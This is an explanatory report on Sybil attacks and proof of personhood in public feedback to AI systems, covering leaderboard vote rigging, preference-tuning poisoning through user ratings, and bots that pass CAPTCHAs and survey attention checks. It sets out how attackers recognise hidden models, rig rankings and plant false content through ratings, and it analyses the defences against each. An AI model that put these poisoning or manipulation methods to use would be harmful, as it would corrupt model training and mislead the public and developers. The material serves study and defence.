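# Sybil Resistance and Proof of Personhood in Mass Public Feedback to AI

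## What is a Sybil attack, and why does it matter for public feedback to AI?

In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part in a system through many accounts that appear to belong to different people. Suppose an AI company holds an online vote on whether its chatbot should give its own opinion when a user raises a disputed political question, or only lay out the main positions. 9,500 people vote once each, 4,900 for laying out the positions and 4,600 for giving an opinion. Another person, who runs 500 accounts, votes for an opinion with all of them. The company announces a result of 5,100 to 4,900 in favour of giving an opinion, and the tally looks the same as if 10,000 people had voted.

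The controller of an account is the person or organisation that decides what it does, regardless of whose name is on it. This vote had 10,000 accounts but only 9,501 controllers. The Sybil share, written *s*, is the fraction of participating accounts that are fake or duplicate. Here it is about 5 per cent (499 in 10,000, since the attacker was entitled to one vote). That was enough to change the result because the margin among honest voters was only 300.

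Companies consult the public in roughly this way. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for the company's models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company intends the code to guide model development from 2027. Government consultations show how large the problem can get. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality. It also singles out public input on AI as an emerging case where organisers need to keep out opinions from invented participants.

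### What a vote changes

Public feedback reaches AI systems by four main routes. Developers collect ratings of a model's answers for preference tuning, which trains the model to produce more answers like those people rated highly, so each vote slightly changes how the model answers everyone. Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes between competing answers, and developers advertise the resulting scores. Microsoft AI, for example, promotes an image model's "best-in-class Arena ELO scores" on the page of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Arena is such a leaderboard, and Elo is a rating formula from chess). In consultations on a model's rules, the staff who write the rules use votes as evidence. In deliberation through AI proxies, which are AI agents that give opinions or vote on behalf of particular people, a proxy's vote affects the group's decision even though the person it represents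 may never have seen the question.

In a consultation, people review the results before acting on them, so fake votes work only if the staff believe them. A leaderboard lacks this safeguard and counts them automatically. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 recruited participants ranked model answers, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and deferred or rejected others. But OpenAI doesn't rely only on recruited participants. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback for many changes since the first version and lists feedback forms among the sources. A form that anyone can fill in is much closer to the vote with the 500 accounts than a recruited panel is.

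### Why a system needs some authority on identity

The term comes from research on computer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Such systems often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur therefore distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they use. In a public vote, the entities are people and the identities are accounts.

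His model's assumptions favour the defender. Every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and nobody can break the cryptography. But participants know each other only through messages, with no direct physical knowledge. The favourable assumptions strengthen his negative result, because a defence that fails under them is unlikely to do better on the real internet.

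Without a trusted authority, a participant has two ways to decide whether a newcomer is distinct from the others. It can test the newcomer itself, or it can rely on participants it has already accepted. Testing means setting a task that one entity could not perform for two identities at once, such as a hard computing puzzle with a deadline. Douceur proves two limits on this:

- If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant, it can pass as ρ identities (rounded down). The puzzle must be easy enough for someone's old phone, so whoever has the computing power of 500 old phones gets 500 votes.
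- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, there is no limit at all. The attacker passes one test, frees its resources and moves on to the next.

Vouching works no better. If the system accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for, then *q* cooperating attackers, or a smaller group with the resources to pose as enough identities, can bring in any number of fakes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single attacker with minimal resources can present one identity to one group of *q* participants, another to the next group, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted.

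To avoid these limits, a system would need participants with nearly identical resources, simultaneous testing of every identity by everyone, and a vouching threshold higher than the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur proves the limits, but his claim that no large system can justify assuming these conditions or bring them about is an engineering judgement. That judgement seems hard to dispute for an open vote on the web.

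Douceur's argument has also become harder to dispute since 2002. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and a request to explain one's vote in writing are both resource tests in Douceur's sense, and the resource they test is human attention. Adler and colleagues point out that reliance on human labour used to limit the scale and quality of deceptive campaigns. An AI agent can now fill in 500 forms and write a different justification in each, so Douceur's ρ has become very large for anyone willing to pay for the computing.

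So a system needs an authority on identity, but its designers may rely on one without noticing. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warned that a technical change to the addresses, made for unrelated reasons, could undo the protection. Similarly, a website that allows one vote per phone number in effect uses the phone companies as its authority, although they never agreed to stop a customer from buying ten numbers.

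Douceur's model deliberately excludes physical presence, which therefore offers another way to resist Sybil attacks. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, uses it in "pseudonym parties", where people gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, then leave one at a time, each collecting one anonymous digital token. Everyone has exactly one body, so ρ is 1. Ford also requires events in different towns to close their doors at the same moment. This is the simultaneity condition again, but here it looks achievable, though the deadline may fall at an inconvenient hour in some time zones.

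### Four questions about a participant

Arguments about fake participation often fail to separate four questions. Is the participant human? Is the participant unique, meaning that they use only one account to take part? Are they entitled to take part? Do they decide independently? The answer can be yes to any three of these questions and no to the fourth.

| Case | Human? | Unique? | Entitled? | Independent? |
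|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot casts one honest voter's only vote, as she instructed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person votes from ten accounts | Yes | No | Yes, to one vote | Yes |
| An adult answers a survey meant for teenagers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A verified person takes money to vote as a buyer wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bot in the first row may not harm the result, but a check for humans would reject it. The person with ten accounts would pass the same check ten times. Having ten accounts is not an attack in itself, because the problem is the organiser counting one person's vote more than once. Ford would let people keep separate accounts for work and hobbies, but would count their votes on any one post only once.

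Writers use the word "unique" in different ways. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) calls an identity "unique" if no two people share it, and "singular" if its holder cannot get a second one. The second question above is about whether an identity is singular in this sense.

Who is entitled to take part depends on a rule the organiser chooses. OpenAI, for instance, required participants in its 2025 study to read English. Organisers cannot tell from someone's face or fingerprints whether that person meets such a rule, and they cannot check anyone against a rule they have not written down.

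Independence is the hardest of the four to establish. Ford describes a buyer who hires many real people to attend a pseudonym party, collect one genuine token each and vote as instructed. The tokens pass every check for duplicates because each belongs to a different person. But if 500 people sell their votes to one buyer, that buyer controls 500 accounts, and the effect on the count is the same as in the opening example. Siddarth and colleagues also recognize this danger, and want membership to be worth more to an honest member than the price it would sell for.

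Proof of personhood is any procedure that shows an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system. It therefore addresses the first two questions. It does not stop people from selling their votes, so an organiser who wants to prevent that needs a different safeguard.

### Issuers, services and zero-knowledge proofs

Many proposals divide the work between two organisations. The issuer checks a person and grants a credential. The service is the website or feedback system that asks for the credential. A bar that accepts driving licences already works this way. The licensing office checks a person once, and the bar relies on that check. But the bar also sees the person's name, birth date and address.

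A personhood credential, as Adler and colleagues define it, is meant to avoid that. It shows that its holder is a person without revealing who they are, and each person can get only one from each issuer. At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received one from it. A state might offer one to each holder of a tax number, for example. Later, when the person wants to vote on a site, her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else.

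A standard example shows how this is possible without any mathematics. A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰), so after 20 correct answers the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

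With a personhood credential, a user proves roughly that "I hold a valid credential from this issuer, and this is the code it produces for your site." The code is a service-specific pseudonym, which is always the same for one person at one service and can't be matched with that person's codes elsewhere. Adler and colleagues require that the codes remain impossible to match even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The attacker with 500 accounts would then send the same code 500 times, and the site would count one vote. If the site accepted credentials from five issuers, she might get five votes. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer for everybody would hold too much power.

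Two weaknesses remain. First, the proof shows that someone enrolled, but not who or what is using the account now. Adler and colleagues expect some people to verify an account and then hand it to an AI system. So, despite its name, the credential is better evidence of uniqueness than of a human presence. Second, the issuer is a trusted authority of the kind Douceur described. A corrupt issuer can create credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy that protects real holders also hides the invented ones. The organisers of a pseudonym party publish the list of tokens, so anyone who attended can compare its length with the size of the crowd. An online issuer needs some substitute for that headcount.

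### Ford's four tests

Ford proposes four tests for any proof-of-personhood method: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. These are separate from the earlier four questions, which were about a participant.

A method is inclusive if practically any real person can use it, regardless of nationality, wealth, education or social connections, and without owning a device. People must also be able to start again after losing everything, including their documents. A method meets the equality test if each person gets one vote and has no realistic way to buy more. Ford rules out phone numbers, internet addresses and credit cards because they fail this test.

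Security requires the method to protect individuals against theft or misuse of their credentials, and to protect the group against fake participants, even when an official or machine inside the system is compromised. Ford defines privacy as more than keeping data secret. It includes the freedom to express one's true preference without surveillance, bribery or threats, so the paid voter from the table counts as a privacy failure. If nobody can watch how a person votes, a buyer can't check that she voted as agreed and has little reason to pay her.

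In Ford's comparison of seven approaches, only pseudonym parties pass all four tests. He helped invent them, and he calls the analysis informal and in many ways subjective, so his grades deserve less weight than the tests. The tests are strict because he wrote them with binding democratic decisions in mind. A method that leaves some people out is probably tolerable for a leaderboard of image models, but it is harder to justify for a vote that settles how a chatbot treats a billion users.

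There is no separate test for whether someone is entitled to take part. Ford thinks that attributes such as nationality or education should not affect anyone's right to participate, so he has little need for one. A company that wants to hear from teenagers, or from the residents of one country, has to ask about such an attribute and find a way to check the answer without learning much else about the person.

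## How much can one actor change by voting many times?

The attacker in the opening example needed 500 accounts because the company counted only one vote from each. Many systems that collect feedback on AI don't have this limit. The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. LMArena's *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Unless something else prevents it, one person could cast 500 votes there from a single account. The damage then depends less on the number of fake accounts than on how the site turns votes into a ranking.

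### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people judge the answer and not the brand.

To rank the models, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. It gives each AI model a score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is:

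P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The site's software looks for the scores that best fit the whole record of votes, then converts them to the scale used in chess. On that scale, equal scores mean an expected win rate of 50 per cent, a lead of 10 points about 51 per cent, and a lead of 100 points 64 per cent. People often call these scores Elo ratings, but true Elo ratings give recent games more weight, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*. The site gives old and new votes equal weight.

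The formula doesn't account for who cast each vote, so a thousand votes from one person have the same effect as one vote each from a thousand people, unless the site removes some before running the calculation. Outsiders can't easily check for repeat voting because Arena's public data leave out voters' identities, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. Very few votes can separate the leading models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes could change the top of the rankings on leaderboards for chat, web design, search and vision.

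### Recognising a model and voting for it

Anyone who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers, because the models' names are hidden. A team from Google and four universities showed that this is easy (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*). They collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained simple classifiers on the words each model tends to use. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised the target model's answers with over 95 per cent accuracy for most of the models. The number of words in an answer was enough on its own for roughly 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

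The team then simulated an attack on a copy of the platform's past votes, leaving the real leaderboard untouched. The simulated attacker requested one comparison after another, voting for the target whenever the classifier identified it and otherwise abstaining. In one case, the attacker needed 696 votes to move a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had 20,071 votes, from second place to first.

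But it also took 45,000 interactions, or comparisons requested by the attacker, because the site picks the models at random. With about 130 models on the simulated leaderboard, each appears in roughly one comparison out of 65, and 696 times 65 is about 45,000. The 696 votes are only 0.04 per cent of the 1.7 million on record, but the 45,000 comparisons are a better measure of the work involved and of how much the site's operators could notice. A script that completed one comparison a minute would need a month.

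The number of votes needed varied a lot with the target. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, while the lowest-ranked model in the simulation climbed four places with 381. Models that already have many votes are usually harder to move, since each new vote is a smaller part of their record.

New models are probably more vulnerable to false votes. Under Arena's April 2026 leaderboard policy, the site lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and may show new models more often than others. A few hundred false votes would be a large share of a total near 1,000, and an attacker would have more chances to vote on a model that appears more often.

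### Why votes on other models help

An attacker who votes in only one comparison out of 65 wastes the other 64. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) describes a way to use them. Suppose model A ranks just behind model B, and the attacker wants A to overtake it. If the site offers a comparison between B and a third model, C, a vote for C lowers B's score, which narrows the gap even though A wasn't in the comparison. The vote also raises C's score. If A has often beaten C, those wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent, so A's score rises a little too.

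This works because the software fits all the scores together, so a vote on any pair can slightly shift every other model's score. Min and colleagues measured the effect using about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. For six target models with an average rank of 92, they compared an attacker who votes only on the target with one who votes in every comparison. After 5,000 comparisons, the first attacker had raised the target one place and the second had raised it five. After 20,000, the gains were five and ten places. In a simulation where the target never appeared, voting on the other models still raised it five or six places.

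Min and colleagues' abstract puts the number of votes needed in the hundreds, but their detailed results start at 5,000 votes for five places, or about 1,000 votes per place. They also count every comparison in the attack as a vote, which Huang and colleagues would call an interaction. Their results should therefore be compared with Huang and colleagues' figure of 45,000 interactions, not 696 votes.

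The method also had little effect near the very top. With 20,000 votes, the models that started third, fourth and fifth each rose by at most one place. It is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to recognise every model and not just one. The classifier that Min and colleagues trained on 25 models identified the right one about 80 per cent of the time.

Fleisig and colleagues studied the problem again in November 2026, using a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Manipulating under 2 per cent of the votes lifted many models two or three places. Manipulating up to 10 per cent lifted some by as many as 20. Again, the models in second to fourth place were harder to move.

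They also describe an attack that uses only honest votes and doesn't require the voter to recognise a model. Someone who knows that a model is unusually good in one language can ask every question in that language and vote for the better answer each time. A filter for dishonest votes would not catch this, but together the votes overstate how good the model is for people who use other languages.

### What the platform does about it

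Huang and colleagues write the attacker's total cost as a sum:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the only real expense is the classifier, which the team puts at $440. A defence has to raise what the attacker spends on accounts or actions. For example, the site could ignore any prompt that had been used before, so that the attacker would need a new prompt and a matching classifier for each action. The team estimates that this would cost about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for the 45,000 interactions. That would deter a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company with a model to sell.

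The real platform was never as open as the $440 case. When the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the platform already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if a model's reply revealed its name. After the report, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's service for telling people from bots. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, named Sybil attacks as a concern, but the planned login was optional.

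In a note published with the study by Huang and colleagues, the platform said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker's votes can look much like anyone else's. Huang and colleagues tested a filter that compares each user's votes with how ordinary users vote. It caught attackers who chose at random whenever their target was absent from a comparison, but an attacker can avoid this by following the public ranking in those comparisons, as an ordinary voter more or less would.

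The proposed defense is for the site to publish slightly wrong scores, so that it can detect attackers whose votes follow those scores too closely. Adding more noise to the scores catches more attackers but makes the leaderboard less accurate for readers.

Min and colleagues had similar trouble. In one test, an attacker who mixed in about 20 per cent normal votes cut the detection rate to 20 per cent and lost less than 15 per cent of the gain in rank. Discarding individual votes with unlikely results helped somewhat, but even the strictest version let the attacker keep at least six of the roughly ten places gained. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence will stop someone with enough money to hire many real people, and aim instead to make an attack expensive.

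Since then, Arena has done more to judge voters by their record. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 it added a filter that removes all votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently and removing duplicate votes from its image and video leaderboards, and the rankings barely changed. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works against a deliberate attacker, since one of the methods Min and colleagues tested was difficult for such a filter to detect even without disguise.

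Two other changes in 2026 may help indirectly. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, after an experiment in which it turned a tenth of those chats into comparisons between two models. That gives an attacker more votes to outweigh. In June, it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that relies partly on what people do, such as whether they download a file or ask the agent to try again. Such behaviour takes more effort to fake than a click, although someone running thousands of sessions could still fake it.

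### When ratings train the model

False votes that rig a leaderboard mislead its readers, and they can also change a model if its developer uses them for preference tuning. Sometimes the same votes are used for both ranking and tuning. In *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Arena describes training on 5 million of its own votes, which moved one image model up to second place on Arena's leaderboard.

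Early research on this danger assumed a powerful attacker. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added examples to two public preference datasets to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Each example contained a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The poisoned examples amounted to between 1 and 5 per cent of the original data. In most experiments, one round of training was enough to double how often the model gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. But someone who can only click a thumbs-up button could not add such examples, because the model writes the answers.

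*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, considers an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who can write prompts and rate answers up or down but can't edit answers or reach the training data. The attacker steers the model into producing a false statement some of the time and rates it up whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may come to prefer the false statement in other conversations too.

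The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked their results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. Their standard training set held 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10 per cent) had poisoned ratings. They tried to plant facts about an invented animal, false financial news, and computer code with a security flaw. They also ran a version in which the attacker wrote directly into the training data, to see how much harder the task is for an ordinary user. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

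| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

The gap between the last two columns matters because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. With ordinary access, the attack on open questions about the animal and the news failed even when the researchers increased the training set to 5,000 examples and poisoned 40 per cent of them. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16 per cent of answers, but a real attacker is unlikely to supply half of a company's ratings.

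The insecure code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model more easily learns to favour something it can already do than to assert something new. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the easiest changes to make are those that strengthen bad habits the model already has.

The training method may matter as well. The figures above come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. The researchers also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and report an effect of 11 per cent on the two-answer test and 5 per cent on open questions. They call this comparable, but it looks much weaker than 51 to 65 per cent.

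In the financial news test, honest ratings mostly failed to outweigh a few hundred bad ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The number of bad examples mattered much more than their share. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the bad examples all pushing the model in one direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and hardly counteract them. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only for a loss of ability would not notice the poisoning.

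Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern at a different stage of training. They planted malicious documents in the collections of text from which models first learn. The number of documents needed for the attack to work stayed nearly constant as the collections grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. The experiments did not involve people's ratings, so they lend the MIT result some support but don't confirm it.

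If the pattern holds for ratings, the share of ratings that come from Sybil accounts is a poor guide to the danger in preference tuning. A hundred consistent ratings on one narrow subject might do about as much harm whether other users supply ten thousand ratings or a million, and one person could give a hundred in an afternoon.

It is still unknown whether this would work on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 only to check that a user could get it to produce the planted statement about half the time (the figure was 43 per cent), and they did not train it. A company may discard suspicious ratings, cap how many it uses from each account, or give more weight to its paid raters, and the researchers could not test such safeguards. They reported their findings to the major providers.

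### The net neutrality comments

The best record of a real attack on a public consultation comes from the 2017 US proceeding mentioned earlier, on a plan to repeal the rules on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by the New York Attorney General's office, traced the sources of the nearly 18 million fake comments. The proceeding received more than 22 million comments in total, so *s* was about 0.8 if each name counts as one account.

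Two operations produced most of the fake comments. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, on a campaign that generated 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit supporters, but instead used the names of real people who had never agreed. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies knew about this. One 19-year-old college student used software to file 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

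The commission repealed the rules, but comments to a US agency are not votes, and it would be hard to show that the fake ones determined the outcome. In a simple count, the two sides' fakes largely cancelled out. But they so outnumbered the remaining 4 million or so comments that the total didn't show what the public thought. Opinion polls attract fake respondents too, though a pollster can choose whom to invite.

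The student needed invented names because each comment was supposed to come from a different person. An attacker does not need them on a leaderboard or feedback button that puts no limit on each person's influence. One account could request all 45,000 comparisons in the simulated attack, and the Sybil share would be zero. If the site allowed each account only 20 comparisons a day, an attacker who wanted to finish within 30 days would need 75 accounts, and the site's safety would depend on how hard it was to get them.

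## Can screening or random sampling keep fake respondents out?

Even after limiting each account's influence, an organiser has to deal with people who open more accounts. The organiser can screen out participants who behave like fakes, or choose at random whom to invite, so that most of an attacker's accounts never receive an invitation. Both methods are fairly cheap and don't require identity documents. Screening works only if fakes behave differently from real people. Most of the evidence on whether they still do comes from researchers' online surveys, which pay respondents a dollar or two.

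### CAPTCHAs

Many sites begin with a CAPTCHA. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI agents on ten kinds, from distorted text to sliding jigsaw pieces. On uncluttered pages, the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, and four of the eight read distorted text without error. The agents did much worse when the test also checked how they reached the answer, for example whether a drag across the screen looked plausible. No agent scored above 45 per cent on this test, and Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 per cent on the same kinds of puzzle.

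Checking the process as well as the answer therefore protects a site better, but the protection is weak if users can try again. An agent that succeeds 45 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once in five independent tries. Developers have released stronger models since this test, and an attacker whose agent still fails can pay a service to solve the CAPTCHAs.

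### A bot that passes attention checks

Surveys often include attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully should get right, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Researchers designed them to catch bored people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a bot to test whether they also stop AI.

The bot has two layers. The first reads the survey page, picks out the questions and options, and turns any audio or pictures into text. The second is a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests) that chooses the answers. For each survey, the program draws a random persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party, using probabilities based on census estimates. The model also keeps a record of its earlier answers. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children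 but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. The first layer then enters the answers as a person might, pausing as if to read, moving the mouse, and making and correcting typing mistakes. A single prompt of about 500 words controls all this and gives no advice on particular questions.

Accounts of the study give either 6,000 or about 43,000 trials. The 6,000 trials were attention checks. Westwood gave the bot 20 different checks 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. The larger number, 43,800, counts every evaluation in the study, across 139 questions. Many of those questions, about things such as rent, personality or politics, have no correct answer, so the pass rate doesn't apply to them.

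Questions meant to expose a machine did no better. One asked respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first five digits of pi if they were a language model, and the bot typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that few people could do, such as writing code in FORTRAN, an old programming language. But it got 75 per cent of US state capitals right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

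To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these tests with the language model alone, without the bot's mouse movements and typing. The 99.8 per cent is therefore good evidence that the bot's answers look human, but hardly any evidence about how it behaves in a browser. Westwood also demonstrated the complete bot on Qualtrics, a widely used survey service, where it entered answers on pages displaying a reCAPTCHA badge, but did not measure its success rate there.

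Each survey cost about five cents to complete, compared with a typical payment of $1.50. Someone with a suitable computer may not need to pay even that. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models on a single machine, and all three passed the attention checks in every run. However, the researchers had built the survey themselves, and its page code clearly labelled the questions and options, which made the task easier.

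Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, depending on the poll, would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so 52 fake responses would be about 3 per cent of a typical sample, and at five cents each they would cost $2.60. Nobody carried out this attack, and an attacker's main difficulty would be getting the accounts into the sample. Westwood acknowledges this, and expects polls that choose people by random phone number or postal address to be immune.

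### The reply from Prolific

Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, thinks the alarm is exaggerated. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's test of seven ways to catch AI agents. Five agents each took the same survey 25 times. Four used commercial products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity), and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The company also recruited 125 people from its participants with the highest approval ratings.

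| Method | AI surveys caught | Human surveys passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 85% |
| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 69% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Prolific's own checker | 100% | 100% |

Prolific and Westwood broadly agree about attention checks. The more successful methods are mostly based on the browser or the person's movements rather than the answers. People made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between 6 and 10. A bot that generates realistic movements, as Westwood's is meant to, might be harder to catch this way. The visual illusions stopped every agent but also rejected 29 per cent of the humans. Westwood warns that difficult tests tend to exclude people with less education and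 those answering in a second language, so a company that used them could get fewer fake respondents but a less representative sample of the public.

Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific funded the research and offers the checker to its customers. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work there, and a third used to advise the company. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate and objects that outside researchers cannot verify the results, because Prolific hasn't given them access to the checker.

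Gordon has a similar complaint about Westwood's bot. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, he notes that Westwood has not shared all the code and invites Westwood to run the bot against Prolific's checks. To prevent misuse, Westwood withheld the part that enters answers into a survey. Both kinds of secrecy are understandable, since publishing the details would make the bot easier to misuse and the detector easier to evade. But testing the bot against Prolific's checks would be more informative than either study alone.

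### How much a perfect score proves

If the checker misses a fraction *p* of AI surveys and the surveys are independent, its chance of catching 125 in a row is (1 − *p*)¹²⁵, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.4 per cent. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit on the error rate as about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error. For the 124 human surveys, that limit is also about 2.4 per cent.

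Even these limits are probably too favourable. The 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, and repeated runs of one agent are not much like independent attackers. Prolific designed only one of the five to avoid detection. That agent took the survey 25 times, so by the rule of three, its miss rate could be as high as 12 per cent. This kind of calculation can't cover an agent that someone else builds after studying the checker. The human participants were also not typical, because of how Prolific chose them.

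A small rate of false alarms matters more when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are AI agents, a checker that catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.4 per cent of people will reject about 238 people along with the 100 agents, so most of the respondents it rejects will be real people.

It is unclear how common AI agents are in practice. A preprint led by Gordon, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It reports agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and in at most 1 per cent elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, says it has found real AI agents on its panels, but puts them at less than 0.1 per cent.

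Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gives much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Careless humans could account for some of this gap, since people may pay more attention with a researcher in the room. The low estimates, in turn, may be too low, because they include only the agents that a company's checker can recognise.

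Gordon also argues that cheating for money makes little sense on a well-run platform, which allows one account per person and limits how many surveys each person can take. This is a good argument about people who want the $1.50 payment, but it is much weaker for a person or group that wants to change how a chatbot discusses an election and is willing to lose money on every response.

### Real people with many accounts

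Catching every AI agent would not stop people from taking part more than once. One large fraud in the American survey industry relied mainly on people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the market research companies Op4G and Slice billed clients over $10 million between 2014 and the beginning of 2025 for work tainted with false survey data. Participants known as "ants" filled in surveys fraudulently, and some of the conspirators took many surveys themselves. The ants received instructions on how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on each survey. The conspirators also encouraged them to use virtual private networks, which hide a user's real internet address.

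Researchers bought this data for serious work. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes a Northwestern University psychologist who had just used Op4G for a US National Institutes of Health project when he learned of the indictments. A detector of AI agents would not have helped him, because the fake respondents, known as "ants", were human.

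Network and device signals are more relevant to uniqueness because they can link accounts to one another. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 per cent of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific. Xu and Malkin suggest that the Mechanical Turk responses may have been coordinated, though neighbouring addresses can also belong to unconnected customers of one internet provider. A lack of related addresses is also weak evidence that respondents are independent, since the ants knew how to hide theirs.

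Some platforms also use device fingerprinting, which recognises a device from details such as its browser version, screen size and installed fonts. Allowing one response per device favours people who own more devices, because a man with ten old phones may look like ten people, and two sisters who share a laptop may look like one person.

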